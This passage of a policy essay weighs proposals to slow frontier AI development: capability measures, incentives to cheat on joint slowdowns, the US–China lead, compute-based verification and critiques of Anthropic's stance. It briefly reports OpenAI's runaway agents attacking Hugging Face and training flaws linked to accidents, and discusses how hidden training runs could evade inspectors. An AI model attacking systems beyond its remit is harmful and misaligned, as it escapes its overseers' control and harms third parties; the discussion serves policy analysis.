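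Kaplan warns that a limit on loss, which is meant to allow more time for safety work, might also lead developers to do more reinforcement learning because they could not pretrain further. That could make alignment worse, for example through faulty training exercises like those that Anthropic suspects contributed to its July accidents.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 230. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.92. If the other divides it into 200 longer tokens, its average is 1.15, which makes it look worse than GPT-3.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models 0.23. Evaluators could solve most of this problem by testing every model on the same unpublished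 text and averaging over characters.

A combined benchmark score such as the AECI also reflects gains from reinforcement learning. A government could, for example, limit a company's best internal model to a gain of 15 points a year. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such points have no natural size. As with IQ, whether a rise from 115 to 130 equals one from 85 to 100 depends on modelling assumptions. A company near its limit would have good reason to argue for different assumptions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

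Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes another approach, which is to measure the process that people fear. It proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Claude models, and another company might distinguish leading from helping differently. Still, the rise is large enough that it would be clear even if the estimate were moderately wrong.

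None of these measures can support a precise speed limit yet. A waiting period needs less precision, because evaluators only have to decide whether a new model is much better than the last approved one. They could require the wait whenever either loss or benchmark scores had clearly improved, so a company could not avoid it by shifting effort from one kind of training to another.

### Why a company would not slow down alone

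Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. Only that company would lose time, though its rivals would share any benefit to public safety.

Suppose two companies each gain 3 points for every month in which both go slowly, and 2 for every month in which both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company gains one more point a month by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer a joint slowdown.

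Suppose the two companies agree to go slowly for 12 months, and either will resume racing if it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats at once and stays hidden for three months gains 3 points. Both companies then race for the remaining nine months and it loses 1 point in each, which leaves it 6 points worse off overall. If it could hide for nine months, it would end up 6 points better off. The agreement works only if outsiders can see unreleased models fairly quickly, since a company can cheat for months without releasing anything.

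A company can gain by breaking an agreement shortly before its fixed end date, even if violations are discovered quickly. With four months left, a company that can hide a violation for three months gains 3 points and loses only 1. An agreement that lasts until safety work reaches a milestone partly avoids this problem, because nobody knows exactly which month will be the last.

A penalty would remove the remaining incentive to cheat. If cheating were always discovered within three months, a developer could never gain more than 3 points from it, so a penalty above 3 points would be enough at any time. The penalty would have to be larger if discovery took longer, and larger still if discovery were uncertain. The fines in state disclosure laws are too small to deter cheating, but under Amodei's second principle regulators could stop a company from releasing or training models.

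OpenAI and Anthropic have revealed a little about their unreleased models by publishing charts that include them. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model from November. Anthropic's shows three, from August, September and November, and the last is well ahead of Fable 5.2, its best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each company now knows roughly how its rival's pretraining is going. But both published voluntarily and chose what to include, and a cheating company would leave out the model it wanted to hide. Embedded evaluators with access to computing records would be more likely to notice a missing training run.

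Companies also need legal permission to coordinate, because joint pacing faces the same obstacle in competition law as the coordinated pausing plan of 2023. Amodei accepts that some forms of joint pacing will need government support. Pachocki's proposal partly avoids the problem because each company would adopt the limits individually, but that could still look like an agreement if the companies negotiated the limits first. Congress could make a narrow exception for safety limits, and an agency could attend the discussions to keep prices and product plans out of them.

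Amodei's principles would make much of this unnecessary by turning the limits into law. Companies would then obey the same rules instead of having to trust one another. Until then, each company has to decide how much to give up without knowing whether its rivals will do the same.

### China and the length of a slowdown

The most common objection to slowing down is that someone else will take the lead. A federal law could address this among American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China.

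That lead limits how much extra time for safety work the United States could gain by slowing down alone. Suppose it is nine months ahead and both countries have been advancing equally fast. If American companies drop to half speed, China catches up after 18 months. The Americans would have made the same progress in nine months at full speed, so they gain nine months. If they stop completely, China catches up after nine months, and they again gain nine. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gives the same amount of extra time. The United States could therefore gain at most about 6 to 12 months without losing its lead, while Amodei hopes for one or two years.

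Export controls on advanced chips could make up the difference. If they slowed China by a quarter, American companies' nine-month lead would last 36 months at half speed, giving them 18 extra months. This is one reason for Amodei to want both a slowdown and stricter controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz tentatively supports them too, and agrees that the United States has room for reasonable precautions.

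The calculations leave out two things. Chinese developers learn from American models and research, so a slower American frontier might slow them too. But stealing a finished model's weights would remove much of the lead at once, and chip controls don't prevent that.

Controls may also make cooperation harder. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* finds Cold War logic in the June essay, with supply chains and export controls separating allied democracies from other countries. *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that dangers on the scale Amodei describes require wider cooperation. It proposes starting with a United Nations process on verification, drawing on experience of arms control between states that distrust each other, and eventually letting an international body restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have more legitimacy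 than a coalition of democracies, but it would probably take years to create, and Amodei expects the danger within months.

The US and Chinese governments have taken one small step, an incident reporting hotline that the White House announced during a Chinese state visit in September 2026. Amodei welcomed it. The hotline doesn't limit training, but it could prevent a serious misunderstanding if runaway agents from one country attacked systems in the other, because officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. They would first need to hear about it from the company, and OpenAI took eight days to discover its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

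A joint slowdown would need verification, and most plans for that rely on tracking computing power. Inspectors can find large data centres and count their chips far more easily than they can find an algorithm. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) calls Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute bad news for these plans. One such plan, Plan A, would let researchers publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them.

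An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 of these chips running at 40% of full speed. A model with 10^25 operations takes about 2,900, which a country could hide much more easily. One commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so Mythos and Fable may have used more. Finding better algorithms also takes many experiments, and McCandlish says computing power remains an important foundation of AI research. Tracking a country's total research computing might work better than looking for individual training runs, but inspectors would need much more access.

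### Doubts about the proposers

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence while calling for restraint. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them. He admits that this works best when a company is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the safest current practices far too weak to justify the second race.

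In reply, Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks this is a good mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in. He also notes that a company can run a race to the top from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. This weakens the case for staying at the front, though a company far behind would have fewer good models to study and less influence over its rivals.

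The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa has asked whether calls for a slowdown are sincere. There is evidence for both answers in Anthropic's record in late 2026. A six-week delay and the transfer of senior capability researchers took real money and time, and publishing training data helps competitors. But Anthropic chose steps it could afford and reverse, began with 14 days although it thinks the law should require at least 60, and had drafted a bill that safety advocates found too weak. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to do much damage. One morning's trading is weak evidence, however, especially for a company that had gone public eleven days earlier.

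Häggström thinks a company that believes it may be helping to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Supporters of this view call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote replies. Amodei rejects stopping as "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build it safely.

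Much of this disagreement is about the size of the danger. A six-week lead would seem trivial if the next few models had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but giving up a place at the frontier would seem wasteful if the chance were very small. A company that stopped would also show governments and rivals, in a way no essay can, that it took its own warnings seriously enough to lose money over them. Both sides can only guess whether rivals would then slow down too or simply hire the company's researchers.

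David Karpf, who studies political communication, objects to AI executives acting as self-appointed regulators. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, similarly describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that writes the first draft of a law can favour tests it already passes. Amodei responds that companies should not regulate themselves. Under his principles, government or licensed testers could block Anthropic's own models, and the lower compute threshold would probably cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals'. This makes simple self-interest a less convincing explanation, but legislators would still need advice from people who do not work for the companies or depend on them for access.

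Amodei also wants federal rules to be a minimum in most areas, with states free to regulate further. He thinks companies that comply with the rules should still be open to lawsuits if they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Their position differs from the 2026 congressional drafts that would have overridden state laws.

President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Republicans in Congress have done little to limit AI development. Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders want a bill but may face resistance from the White House. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, so it will probably have to decide whether to extend the delay before Congress passes a bill.
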